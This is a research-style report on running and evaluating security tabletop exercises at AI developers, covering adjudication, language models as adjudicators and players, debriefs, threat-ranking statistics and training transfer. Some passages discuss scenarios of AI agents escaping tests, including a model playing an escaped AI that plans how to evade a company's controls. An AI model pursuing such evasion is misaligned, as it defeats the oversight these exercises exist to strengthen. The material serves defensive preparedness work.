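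Wargamers still use both rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules decide the result, and free adjudication, in which the facilitator decides it using professional judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the facilitator change the result. Matters that nobody foresaw, such as whether a journalist believes the company's denial, practically require judgement. Rules are better for events that recur, such as attempted thefts.

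The designers of Intelligence Rising acknowledge that they influence how the game turns out. Avin and colleagues admitted that results in the unstructured games depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked. They also assumed very fast progress in AI, partly because it made the game more engaging, and stressed this bias to players in every debriefing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the facilitators' bias too. According to CSER, codifying the rules made sessions more consistent and allowed less expert people to run them. But it also moved some of the bias from the facilitator to the designer who set the bonuses in advance.

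A facilitator who works for the developer also has a career to think about. Someone from the security department might let attacks succeed a little too often, which would support a request for a larger budget. Someone who reports to the head of research might produce more false alarms. Either could do this unintentionally. Two facilitators from different departments could run the session together, or the company could bring in an outsider, who would have less at stake but know less about how the company works.

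Several remedies cost little:

- The facilitator states the odds and the reason for them before rolling the dice, and a note-taker writes both down. Otherwise events can break the game's own rules without anyone noticing, a fault that specialists call the "hand wave".
- For an important ruling, several people estimate the odds separately and reveal their numbers at the same moment. The wargame designer Mouat recommends taking the median in groups of fewer than about twenty, so that one extreme opinion doesn't decide the result.
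- After the game the facilitator reveals everything that was secret, and the players record which rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues used this to challenge their own biases and gaps in knowledge.
- Someone who didn't write the scenario reads the record and counts how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

Asking five people for odds on every move would stall the game, so the organiser should do this only for rulings that could produce a lesson, such as how many customers the company would lose because of a halt.

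### Language models as adjudicators

A language model can adjudicate at any hour without tiring, which makes it attractive for exercises that a company wants to repeat every month. Epstein, of the Long Game Project, used one of the project's exercises to test how consistent such rulings are. The exercise covers the aftermath of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and its seven roles include the lab, the investigators, the regulator and the next generation of agents.

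In this exercise a player proposes an action, states its chance of success and lists points for and against. The adjudicator turns this into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein took 378 such actions from nine games with scripted players, kept every die roll the same and changed only the adjudicator. In one case a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and 2 was added to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was allowed to choose its own numbers, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

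Epstein then had the models rule again on the same actions to see how often they would contradict themselves.

| Method | Who sets the target | Results changed on a repeat: Opus 5 | Results changed on a repeat: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | None | None |
| Semi-rigid | The rulebook, with adjustments by the model | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Free | The model | 15.9% | 13.5% |

With free judgement, roughly one result in seven depended on which run of the same model the players happened to get. Switching models added only about 3 percentage points to this, a difference that nine games can't confirm. An organiser should therefore choose the method before worrying about the model. These results don't show that the rulebook is more accurate, because Epstein measured only consistency, and a rule can give the same wrong result every time.

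The overall success rate can hide changes to individual results. A panel of four models from different developers reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, so the total rose by only 8. The amount of disagreement within the panel also didn't predict which rulings were fragile. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and how often that finding appeared changed with every repeat.

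Semi-rigid adjudication is probably the sensible choice for a developer. A model starts from a written table of odds, may adjust them within limits if it gives reasons, and can be overruled by a human. Epstein's players followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a strange ruling or exploit one. The model may also refuse a request on safety grounds, as one did in Epstein's pilot and as commercial models did when Hugging Face wanted help analysing the attack it suffered. It would be better to discover this before the exercise than while the chief executive is waiting for a result.

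### Language models as players

Language models can also fill empty seats, such as a rival company or a foreign government, when only the developer's own staff are available. Evidence from 2025 suggests that they don't play quite as people do. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The models did at least as well as the best of 240 classical strategies. They detected changes in an opponent's strategy but adapted more slowly than people did.

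*WGSR-Bench* (2025) reports a much larger gap on reasoning tasks drawn from wargames. Even the weakest of three groups of people beat the best of three models, DeepSeek R1, by nearly 29 points. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is weak evidence of how well a current one would play.

A lack of variety in models' play may be a more lasting concern. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared people's and models' estimates of the payoffs of various games. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning resembled one another more than they resembled people. Reasoning models came closer to the human answers but still differed on particular games. If current models are similarly alike, a hundred sessions with copies of one model would produce far less variety than a hundred groups of people, while looking like much stronger evidence than they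 are. A developer can test this by giving the same decision to ten small groups of staff and to ten runs of the model, then comparing the spread of the answers.

Having a model play the escaped AI would partly solve Adler's problem, since a strong model could devise plans that a human player wouldn't. But the model would have to work out how to evade the company's controls, so the developer should run the session on an isolated system and guard the transcripts as carefully as the scenario. The same model shouldn't both play the AI and judge whether its escape succeeded, because researchers have found that models tend to favour their own output.

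Models are probably most useful for testing a game before staff play it. An organiser can have them play a draft twenty times overnight, then check for a move that always wins, a role with nothing to do or a dice bonus that decides every game. These are faults in the rules, so the organiser can fix them even if the models don't behave like people.

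## Debriefing, and measuring whether a shared threat model has formed

When an exercise stops, each player knows only part of what happened. The engineer saw the logs, the lawyer saw the contract, and perhaps only the facilitator knows which alert was real. In the debrief, the players combine these accounts, decide which lessons to trust, and agree on what to change. The debrief is also a good time to check whether they now share a threat model, since people can leave a session feeling united and still disagree about what to worry about.

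### Running the debrief

Avin and colleagues give one of the few published descriptions of a debrief after a game about AI. The players learn what was hidden, record the rulings they dispute, judge how well each role did against its own goals, and say what surprised them. That suits a game about possible futures, but a developer also needs to learn why its own staff acted as they did, which takes longer. An hour is a reasonable minimum after a half-day exercise, and an organiser who is running late should cut an inject rather than the debrief.

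Suppose the exercise was the fast theft of model weights, in which the file leaves at 1 gigabit per second and the first alert comes at 1:40 a.m. The on-call engineer hears that a backup was due that night, hesitates, and cuts the connection at 3:20. The debrief could run like this:

1. Everyone writes for ten minutes before anyone speaks. They note what they thought was happening at each decision, what they would have done alone and what they wished they had known. Otherwise the chief executive may speak first, and five other people may remember having thought the same.
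2. The facilitator reveals the private timeline, and the players mark when they learned each fact and whom they told. It turns out that the lawyer received a message at 2:25 saying that the backup had been cancelled, and kept quiet because the engineer could surely see the schedule. The engineer couldn't. About a fifth of the model left between 2:25 and 3:20.
3. The group goes through the decisions one at a time and asks for the reasons, allowing only what the person knew at that point. "What would have made you cut it at 2:40?" works better than "Why did you wait?", which invites a defence. The written notes help because, after the reveal, people find it hard to recall that they ever believed in the backup.
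4. The players work out which lessons came from the game itself. The backup team ignored the phone for 20 minutes because the facilitator ruled that it did, and the real team might answer in two. If a lesson depends on that ruling, someone should check the facts before the company spends money on a remedy.
5. The group turns each remaining lesson into an action with one person's name and a date. "Improve communication" is too vague. "Show the backup schedule on the on-call engineer's alert page by 15 January" is specific enough, and the head of infrastructure can own it.

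Someone other than the facilitator should lead the discussion of what came from the game, since that discussion will examine the facilitator's rulings. The company should also keep the individual notes, because they are the only record of what people believed before they heard one another.

### What research on teams means by a shared mental model

A mental model is the organised knowledge a person uses to explain how something works and predict what it will do next. A team has a shared mental model when its members' knowledge of the task and of one another is similar enough for them to coordinate without discussing every move. A shared threat model is a shared mental model of attacks and failures.

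*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 independent studies covering about 1,500 teams. Teams whose members had more similar mental models tended to perform better. The correlation, corrected for imprecise measurement, was 0.33 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.11, so similarity accounts for roughly 11 per cent of the variation in performance between teams, which makes it useful, but other factors account for most of the variation.

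They also examined how well teams planned, coordinated and backed one another up. This result depended on how researchers had measured similarity.

| How researchers measured members' mental models | Correlation with working together | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All methods combined | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Rating how closely pairs of concepts are related | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Arranging concepts on a map or sorting cards | 0.17 | 0.31 |
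| Questionnaires and rating scales | −0.05 | 0.39 |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus explain the odd bottom row by noting that a questionnaire captures what people think but not how they connect one thing with another. They found that only methods that capture those connections predicted how well a team worked together. The row rests on five studies for working together and six for performance, and they warn against reading much into fine comparisons between methods. The studies also had no common vocabulary. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) note that an earlier review had found more than 50 terms for measures of what teams know collectively.

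*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) is a larger analysis that pooled 107 independent studies. It found a similar overall correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance, ranging from 0.22 to 0.42 for different kinds of team. Team cognition is the broader term, which includes knowing who knows what as well as holding similar views. The correlation was 0.41 in teams that depended heavily on outsiders. A developer's crisis group is such a team, because it may need a supplier, a testing contractor and a government agency within the same hour.

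Niler and colleagues reason that shared knowledge matters most when a team has few other ways to coordinate, such as clear lines of authority. If they are right, a developer can partly make up for a weak shared threat model by naming one person who may halt a run. This would take less effort than getting six people to agree about the threat from Chinese intelligence.

None of this proves that making people's views more similar will improve their performance. Working well together may instead lead teams to agree. Niler and colleagues report that earlier work found stronger links between the two in field settings and in non-experimental studies. We would expect this if part of the correlation has other causes, but it could also be because real teams have more at stake than laboratory volunteers. The settings they list include board rooms, cockpits and nuclear power plants, but no AI developers.

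The standard definition, from Cannon-Bowers and Salas, requires a team's knowledge to produce accurate explanations and expectations. But the 2010 analysis measured only whether members' models resembled one another, and excluded studies that compared them with an expert's. A developer therefore can't use its correlation of 0.33 to judge what happens when everyone shares the same mistake.

### Ranking the same threats three times

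A developer can measure agreement by asking the six people who would have to act together to privately rank five threats, each described in one sentence, by the harm they expect over the next year. They rank the most serious threat 1 and allow no ties. They do the ranking a few days before the exercise, at the end of the debrief, and three months later. The people and the wording have to stay the same, or the comparison means little.

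In the invented example below, the exercise was about a state stealing model weights. Each cell lists the ranks given by the security lead, research lead, chief executive, lawyer, on-call engineer and head of policy, in that order.

| Threat | Ranks before | Total | Ranks just after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals the model weights | 1, 5, 3, 3, 1, 2 | 15 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
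| Criminals get in through a supplier's software | 2, 4, 1, 5, 4, 1 | 17 | 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 12 |
| An employee leaks algorithmic insights | 3, 3, 5, 1, 3, 3 | 18 | 3, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 18 |
| Someone tampers with the training data | 4, 2, 2, 4, 2, 5 | 19 | 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 24 |
| An agent escapes from a test | 5, 1, 4, 2, 5, 4 | 21 | 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 29 |

Kendall's W, a standard statistic, turns such rankings into one number between 0 and 1. If opinions cancelled out completely, every threat would have the same total, here 18. The more people agree, the further the totals spread from 18. The formula is

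W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of people, n is the number of threats and S is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average. With six people and five threats, this simplifies to S divided by 360.

Before the exercise, the totals differ from 18 by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3. The sum of the squared differences, S, is 20, so W is 20/360, or about 0.06. Afterwards the differences are 11, 6, 0, 6 and 11, which makes S 314 and W 314/360, or about 0.87, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

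Six people who ranked the threats at random would still get an average W of about 0.17, so the group in the example began with no meaningful agreement. In an exercise this small, W has to reach roughly 0.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A rise from 0.1 to 0.25 is too weak as evidence of agreement to report to the board.

W can also hide factions. If three security people rank five threats in the same order and three researchers rank them in reverse, each threat's ranks add up to 18 and W is 0, even though the members of each group agree perfectly with one another. Someone should look at the individual sheets as well as W. Six senior people are easy to identify from their rankings, so only one trusted person should see the names.

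The third ranking is the hardest to interpret. If W has fallen back to 0.06 after three months, the exercise probably had little lasting effect. If it is still 0.87, the effect may have lasted, or a real incident may have led everyone to similar rankings. Anyone who had ranked these threats in June 2026 would probably have changed the order after the Hugging Face break-in in July, with or without an exercise. A developer can allow for this by having six similar employees fill in the same sheets without taking part in the exercise. Rankings that never change aren't a sign of success either, because a threat model should change when the evidence does.

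DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus did not include W among the measures they compared, so their 0.33 may not apply to it. A ranking, like their questionnaires, leaves out how people connect events. Two people may both put theft of the weights first while one imagines a hacker and the other a bribed colleague, and they would look in different places when an alarm sounded. The sheet could ask each person to describe the most likely route in one sentence. For a fuller check, each person could put eight cards, such as "suspend the account", "save the logs" and "tell the chief executive", in the order they would act, and the organiser could compare the sequences. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concede that card sorting takes a lot of time and labour, so it is probably best saved for the few people who would be on the call at night.

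### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The group in the example agreed strongly after playing through a vivid story about theft by a state. Suppose that before the exercise, someone outside the group had sealed a reference ranking of threats, based on the company's incidents and outside experts' estimates. This ranking, invented like the rest of the example, puts escaping agents first, followed by supplier software, leaks by employees, tampering and, last, theft by a state.

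Spearman's rank correlation compares each person's order with the reference. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the exact reverse. The six people averaged about −0.17 before the exercise and about −0.53 afterwards. Their rankings had become more alike but further from the reference. The research lead, who was the best-informed person in the room, had started with a good answer that put escaping agents first and had a correlation of 0.6. Because of the exercise, the lead moved escaping agents to fourth, and the correlation fell to 0. A manager who looked only at W would have seen more agreement and called the exercise a success.

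A real reference ranking would be open to dispute. Incident records miss undetected incidents and are nearly useless for something as rare as a state stealing a frontier model. Outside experts can judge rare events, but the specialists RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about the most capable attackers. If the experts' own rankings have a low W, the developer has no single right answer to score its staff against and should record the range instead.

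A second scenario tests whether people are ranking threats or just remembering the last plot. A month after the theft exercise, the same six people could play one about a compromised supplier and fill in the sheet again. If supplier software jumps to first place and theft drops to third, the rankings depend on which scenario people played last. The ranking deserves more trust if the order changes only a little and people can point to facts they learned.

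### Evidence from games about AI

The evidence that AI games change players' beliefs comes mostly from the people who run the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report from Intelligence Rising that big changes in belief are possible, but they label this as the facilitators' impression. Facilitators see players while they are excited, rarely see them three months later, and cannot see what they privately believed on arrival.

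A proper evaluation would help a great deal. In the February 2025 journal version of their study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that evaluations with participants had taken place and that a separate work would discuss them, but that work does not appear to have been published. The early account by Avin and colleagues reports high satisfaction, with most players interested in playing again, but people can enjoy a game without changing their beliefs.

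Participants' own accounts are more specific, though they probably come from the people on whom the game made an impression. Adler, who played the AI in a session based on *AI 2027*, wrote that the role gave him an interesting perspective on what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. But he and the organisers already believed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the session may have made that belief more vivid without changing it. The attendee who left the Johns Hopkins exercise convinced that no government plan existed is a more useful case, because someone can check whether there is a plan.

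None of these sources measures whether the group members' views moved closer together. Every player could change their mind dramatically and the group could still be as divided as before. No AI developer appears to have published even a simple before-and-after ranking, which would take its staff about ten minutes each time.

### Whether players learn the designers' worldview

Sceptics can object that a vivid game mainly passes on its designers' beliefs. The designers of Intelligence Rising have been open about wanting to influence players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that one of the game's two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, to shift players' expectations. In the session Adler describes, AI abilities advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.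 Both games let players experience fast progress without giving them a way to discover that progress is slow.

Outsiders may then take the result as independent confirmation. Axios reported in 2025 that six years of these simulations "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition in AI. A game that puts its players in a race can't be evidence for that alarm, though the alarm may well be justified. The same thing can happen inside a developer. A security team might write a scenario about theft by a state, the executives might come out frightened of it, and the team might then cite their fear in its next budget request.

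But every organisation already has assumptions about threats, and most of them are unwritten. Once a designer writes down that a model escapes in month three or that a rival never slows down, a research lead can say that it is wrong and explain why. There is also a case for having people play through a future they would dismiss on paper. Avin and colleagues cite work by DeWeerd, who found that readers tended to reject any prediction that differed from their own, yet accepted the same kind of event once it had happened. CSER describes Intelligence Rising as a way for decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions, which requires a game that can contradict them.

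This reply is reasonable, but it depends on players seeing the assumptions and having time to challenge them. A research lead can't dispute a dice bonus that only the facilitator has seen. At the start of the debrief, the facilitator could hand out a list of the five or six most important assumptions and ask each player which one they would change and whether their conclusion would still hold. Designers who have deliberately exaggerated something, such as the speed of progress, should say by how much.

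A developer can also test the objection directly by giving one group the exercise and another a two-page memo with the same facts and assumptions, then comparing how each group ranks the threats before and after. If the players move much further towards the designers' ranking than the readers do, but can't give better reasons, then they were persuaded by the drama of the exercise.

### Disagreements worth keeping

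A company's security lead, research lead and chief executive know different things, so full agreement would be a strange goal. Niler and colleagues note that knowing who knows what predicts performance better than holding similar knowledge. The chief executive doesn't need to understand network logs as the engineer does, but does need to know that the engineer understands them and the lawyer doesn't. The organiser can check this in the debrief by asking everyone to write down whom they would call to find out whether a server is on the approved list. If six participants named six different people, that would be a more serious problem than a low W.

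Disagreement is dangerous when it would delay an urgent action, so everyone should give the same answer about who may halt a run, what evidence shows that an alarm is false, and who calls the authorities. A research lead who thinks a rule is too strict should raise the objection in the debrief rather than during an incident.

When the evidence can't settle a disagreement about likelihood, though, the group should usually preserve it. In the ranking example, the company would have been better off if the research lead had held out. Security staff routinely see attacks from outside, while researchers see agents behave oddly in tests, and each group may be right about the part it sees. Averaging their views into one official ranking loses that information and discourages people from raising unpopular worries in the future.

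Executives also often disagree with security staff because they weigh the harm of delay differently. A chief executive and a security lead may both put the chance of a breach at 5 per cent, yet only one would accept that risk to launch on time. More discussion of attackers won't resolve this. The company has to decide how much risk it will take and who has the authority to take it. The debrief notes should record the dispute as one about risk tolerance rather than facts.

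Role-play may even help bring out such differences. Avin and colleagues cite research by Duke and Geurts, who found that role-play in political settings can reduce the danger of groupthink, in which a group discusses only the options that are easy to accept. That benefit disappears if the debrief pushes everyone towards a single view. A dissenter could instead write down their ranking and one observation that would change it, such as six months of tests in which no agent reaches an outside server. The organiser can build the next scenario around that observation.

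## Whether trained skills carry over to the job

An engineer who handles an alert perfectly in a drill may still hesitate over a real one four months later. Researchers call the use of training at work "transfer". According to *Transfer of Training* (Baldwin and Ford, 1988), people must generalise what they learned to the job and maintain it over time. The engineer might remember the pause rule but not realise that a strange message from a supplier calls for it, or might recognise the problem but have forgotten how to give the stop order.

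People also try harder when they know someone is watching. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a research summary for child welfare agencies, distinguishes maximum transfer, which is what trainees can do when prompted to make an effort, from typical transfer, which is what they do unprompted in ordinary work. An announced drill measures maximum transfer, but a developer depends on what staff do unprompted at 3 a.m.

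### Four levels of evaluation

The most popular way to judge training is Kirkpatrick's four-level model, which dates from 1959. The right-hand column applies it to the night-halt exercise.

| Level | What it covers | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants liked the training and found it useful | A form at the end of the session |
| Learning | What they know or can do afterwards | A new practice alert a few weeks later |
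| Behaviour | What they do at work | An unannounced alert on an ordinary shift |
| Results | What the organisation gains | Less damage and fewer needless halts over several years |

A before-and-after ranking of threats belongs to the learning level, because it records what people believe and not what they do.

Most organisations measure how trainees react to a course, but few measure whether it changes their behaviour at work. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003), in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, cite an industry survey in which 78 per cent of organisations measured reactions, 32 per cent learning and 7 per cent results for the organisation. They give the figure for behaviour as 9 per cent in one passage and 19 per cent in another. They also found little reason to believe that people who like a course learn more from it or work differently afterwards.

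Reports on emergency exercises follow the same pattern. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* says that more than 85 per cent of participants in pandemic exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but a survey completed at the end of an exercise can't show whether they were.

Forms are popular partly because they are cheap and give results right away, while a real emergency may not come for years. Another reason, which Baldwin, Ford and Blume point out in *The State of Transfer of Training Research*, is that a trainer whose employer expects a well-received course has little incentive to measure transfer, which is harder to achieve. Some exercises are also hard to score. Capps and Ellis wanted players of their insider-threat simulation to think about hard problems, and they accepted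 that a case might have several good answers or none. A developer could still score such an exercise by checking whether players asked for the evidence that would distinguish the innocent explanation from the guilty one.

### How much training carries over

Most of this research reports Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.62, the average trained person would do better than about 73 per cent of untrained people.

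Arthur and colleagues pooled 397 results on workplace training from 1960 to 2000. The average effect was between 0.60 and 0.63 standard deviations at each of four levels: trainees' reactions, their learning, their behaviour on the job, and results for the organisation. These averages can't show how much of the learning carries over to the job, because different studies measured different levels. In the 17 cases where researchers measured both learning and behaviour in the same people, the effect fell from 0.66 for learning to 0.44 for behaviour. A developer that tests its staff only at the end of an exercise should therefore expect to overestimate the benefit on the job, perhaps by half. Even the lower figure may be too high, because nearly all the results came from journal articles, and journals tend to favour studies that find an effect.

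In 2010, Blume and colleagues combined 89 studies covering about 12,500 people to examine why some people use their training more than others. According to a summary by Growth Engineering, a training vendor, the strongest predictor was cognitive ability, with a correlation of 0.37, followed by voluntary participation, supervisor support and the organisation's climate for using new skills. That correlation accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences between people, so no single factor gives a developer much control over the outcome. QIC-WD notes that researchers most often measure transfer by asking trainees about it. Someone who enjoyed a course and likes their manager may report more transfer than a colleague would observe.

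Training whole teams tends to moderately improve their knowledge, teamwork and performance, though the gains vary with the content of the training, the size of the team and whether its members stay together.

### What a debrief adds

The evidence on debriefs is stronger than most evidence on exercises, because researchers have compared people who had a debrief with people who didn't, or the same people before and after one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples and found an average effect size (d) of 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. They describe the full figure as a 25 per cent improvement, which corresponds to a move from the 50th to the 75th percentile of the comparison group. It doesn't mean that a team will stop a run in 25 per cent less time.

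Forty of the 46 samples came from simulated tasks. The six from real settings had a d of 0.56, so some benefit seems to remain outside the simulator, but six samples are few. Many studies didn't assign people at random. The effect was also larger in subjective ratings (d = 1.07) than in objective measures (d = 0.58). A developer should plan with the lower figures and take its measurements from system logs where it can.

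The average debrief in these studies lasted only about 18 minutes, and longer debriefs showed no clear advantage. A half-day exercise with six departments gives participants more to discuss than a short simulation, so an hour may still be reasonable, but 15 minutes is probably enough for a monthly ten-minute alert. Debriefs with a facilitator did much better than those without one (0.75 against 0.25), though the lower figure comes from only two samples.

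Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information and didn't face punishment for what they said. A manager who explains to the team what it did wrong isn't holding a debrief by this definition, so the 0.67 doesn't apply to it.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

Hospitals in Manchester had the rare experience of rehearsing a disaster weeks before facing a similar one. On 22 March 2017, in a tabletop exercise called Elsa, 108 health workers, mostly commanders, discussed a new plan for distributing mass casualties among hospitals. A week later, an exercise called Socrates tested the plan in real time with 187 simulated casualties from a suicide bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people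 and leaving 116 in need of treatment.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 responders, nearly all from Manchester, for *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who hadn't, with average ratings of 3.61 and 3.06. That was the only clear difference in 18 comparisons of how the two groups saw the response. They rated their own performance about equally, and 92 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other said their main role had been clear.

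Interviews with 21 responders were more favourable. One doctor had learned in the exercise, Socrates, to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and said that this changed decisions on the night and saved lives. Staff had fixed problems with the blood supply. Managers used the new distribution plan while it was still in development because the exercise had given them confidence in it. Another responder panicked for a couple of minutes, found the action card that listed what to do, and then worked "like clockwork".

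Skryabina and colleagues go too far in calling this "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, because responders judged themselves months afterwards and were not randomly assigned to the exercises. But the survey may also understate the benefit. Some people who had missed the exercises said they were glad to follow colleagues who knew what to do, and everyone worked under a plan that the exercises had improved. Both effects would make those who attended and those who didn't look alike, even if the exercises had helped the whole hospital.

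Socrates seems to have been more useful than Elsa. Of those who attended Socrates, 86 per cent said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38 per cent for Elsa. Only 13 people answered about Elsa, and eight of them had been to both, so this is weak evidence that acting out a response works better than discussing it. Acting it out needn't be expensive. Socrates used the Emergo Train System, a low-fidelity simulation, and *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that such simulations can bring many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises.

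### Other health exercises and cyber exercises

Manchester is unusual because most research on exercises ends long before any emergency. A 2017 scoping review by Skryabina and colleagues found many reports of immediate benefits, such as a better understanding of roles, but very limited evidence of lasting effects. The evidence had changed little by 2025, when *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues) reviewed 15 studies. Ten described a single exercise, and only six gave enough detail to meet more than half of the quality criteria. One study, of a virtual smallpox exercise, surveyed participants again after one month and six months, and a developer could easily do the same.

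Official records are similar. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, a review of European health-security documents from October 2026, lists 21 observations about exercises and learning. Seven of these included evidence from a completed exercise, and one included evidence from a real event.

Cyber exercises most closely match a developer's work but have been studied less. In *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) reviewed tabletop exercises used to teach computing and security and found relatively few published papers. *Scenario-based incident response training*, by Angafor, Yevseyeva and Maglaras, describes how they designed and ran a virtual exercise for one business that had moved to remote work during the pandemic. Their account is useful to organisers, but one business's experience can't establish how much an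 exercise improves the response to a later attack.

### Which skills carry over, and why

The best-supported benefits of exercises are that people know the plan, their own role and whom to call, and have practised working together. There is much less evidence that exercises improve judgement in a crisis nobody foresaw. The Manchester doctor who kept operating theatre space free made a better judgement, but about a problem the exercise had presented two months earlier. No responder had to invent a plan for an entirely different kind of attack.

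Similar cues help skills carry over from training to the job. QIC-WD calls using a skill in a very similar task "near transfer" and using it in a very different one "far transfer". An engineer who has practised with the real alert page, on the phone they carry at night, will meet the same cues in an incident. But the National Academies caution that training generally can't cover all the circumstances people will meet, so a good programme should also teach them to cope with variation. Drills should therefore keep the same alert page but vary the cause of the alert.

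People tend to dislike varied practice. Baldwin and colleagues describe a college baseball team in which one group practised against 15 fastballs, then 15 curveballs, then 15 changeups, while another faced the same 45 pitches in mixed order. The first group hit better in practice, but the second hit better in games. Learners and trainers usually prefer the orderly version and believe that it teaches more, so a developer that chooses exercises by participants' ratings could end up with the worse training. Engineers would find an exercise with ten real breaches in a row satisfying, whereas a mixture of breaches, false alarms and unclear cases would frustrate them but probably prepare them better.

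People remember an answer better when they have to retrieve it than when they reread it, so an engineer should write down a decision, even a wrong one, before the facilitator explains the rule. Feedback then corrects the mistake before it becomes a habit. Skills also usually last longer when people spread practice over months than when they do it all in one day. The responder whose work went smoothly in Manchester wasn't sure it would have gone as well six months after the exercise. Twelve short alerts over a year are therefore a better use of an engineer's time than one long annual session.

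Finally, people need a chance to use what they learned and a manager who wants them to. *The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011) lists support, opportunity to perform and follow-up among the factors most consistently linked with transfer. If a research lead complains about the first needless pause, staff may hesitate to call another, even after a good exercise. Blume and colleagues also found that most predictors mattered more for "open" skills, where people have freedom in how to act, than for "closed" skills, which should be performed the same way every time. Deciding whether the evidence justifies a stop order is an open skill, while giving the order is a closed one, so the manager's attitude probably matters more for the decision than for carrying it out.

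The evidence on follow-up is mixed. QIC-WD lists goal-setting after training among the measures with no significant link to transfer. Baldwin and colleagues report a later study in which sales managers who specified how and when they would use a skill applied more of it on the job. An example of such a plan is "If I still can't tell from the logs by 3:20, I will stop the run." Writing one takes little time, so it is worth trying despite the doubtful evidence.

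### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Hospitals have treated bomb victims for generations, while AI developers have only a few public cases of escaped agents, most of them from 2026. An exercise based on those cases should help if something similar happens again, but it gives much less assurance about a kind of failure nobody has seen. But a developer's monitoring presumably produces alerts far more often than a city suffers a bombing, and the logs record when people responded. Developers could therefore measure how staff behave on the job much more easily than hospitals can, at least for the ordinary alerts that come before a crisis.

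Fast-changing systems are a more serious problem. The Manchester plan was improved between March and May but otherwise stayed the same. OpenAI changed its stop procedure twice between August and November 2026, so an engineer who had thoroughly practised an earlier version could have lost time by following it out of habit. Developers should repeat the short drill whenever the procedure changes, even if no drill is due. Knowing who may decide and what counts as proof should stay useful longer than knowing which command to type.

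Staff turnover reduces a team's level of training even if nobody forgets anything. If, for example, a quarter of on-call staff leave or change jobs each year, the chance that all five members of a team are still there after six months is only about 49 per cent. A developer should redo this calculation with its own turnover rate. If the result is near one half, an annual session for everybody won't be enough, and new members will need the exercise when they join the rota.

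The comparison is weakest on speed. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert. Excellent training might have halved that time, a very good result by the standards of most of the studies above, but the agents would still have had almost three hours. Where an agent can do serious harm in minutes, software has to make the initial stop. People then need training in the later steps, such as checking that the stop worked, finding other copies of the agent and deciding whether to restart.

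### A study that a developer could run

None of the evidence above comes from inside an AI developer, so a developer would learn more from running its own small experiment than from another satisfaction survey. A developer with 12 on-call teams, for example, should assign whole teams rather than individuals to the training or comparison group, because in Manchester the benefit seems to have spread between colleagues.

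1. Before any training, each team handles one practice alert, which gives a baseline. The organiser fixes the main outcome in writing and deposits it with an outside assessor.
2. Someone draws six teams by lot. They do the exercise now, while the other six receive the same written procedure and wait.
3. Between three and four months later, each team gets two unannounced alerts through the normal paging system, on different nights. Both come from a copy of the cluster. One is a breach, and the other is a false alarm that the logs clearly disprove.
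4. A scorer who doesn't know which teams had the exercise reads the logs. The main outcome is the number of minutes until the engineer makes the decision that the rule requires, averaged over the two alerts. A wrong or missing decision counts as the full 30 minutes, so a team can't do well by halting everything.
5. The waiting teams then do the exercise, and all 12 get new alerts three months later. This shows whether the late starters catch up and whether the early ones have faded.

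Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when, and should be told to treat every alert as real. A supervisor must be able to cancel a test immediately if a real incident begins. Managers shouldn't see individual scores, or engineers will start working out which alerts are tests. Teams that lose members should stay in the group they were assigned to, because turnover is part of what the developer wants to study.

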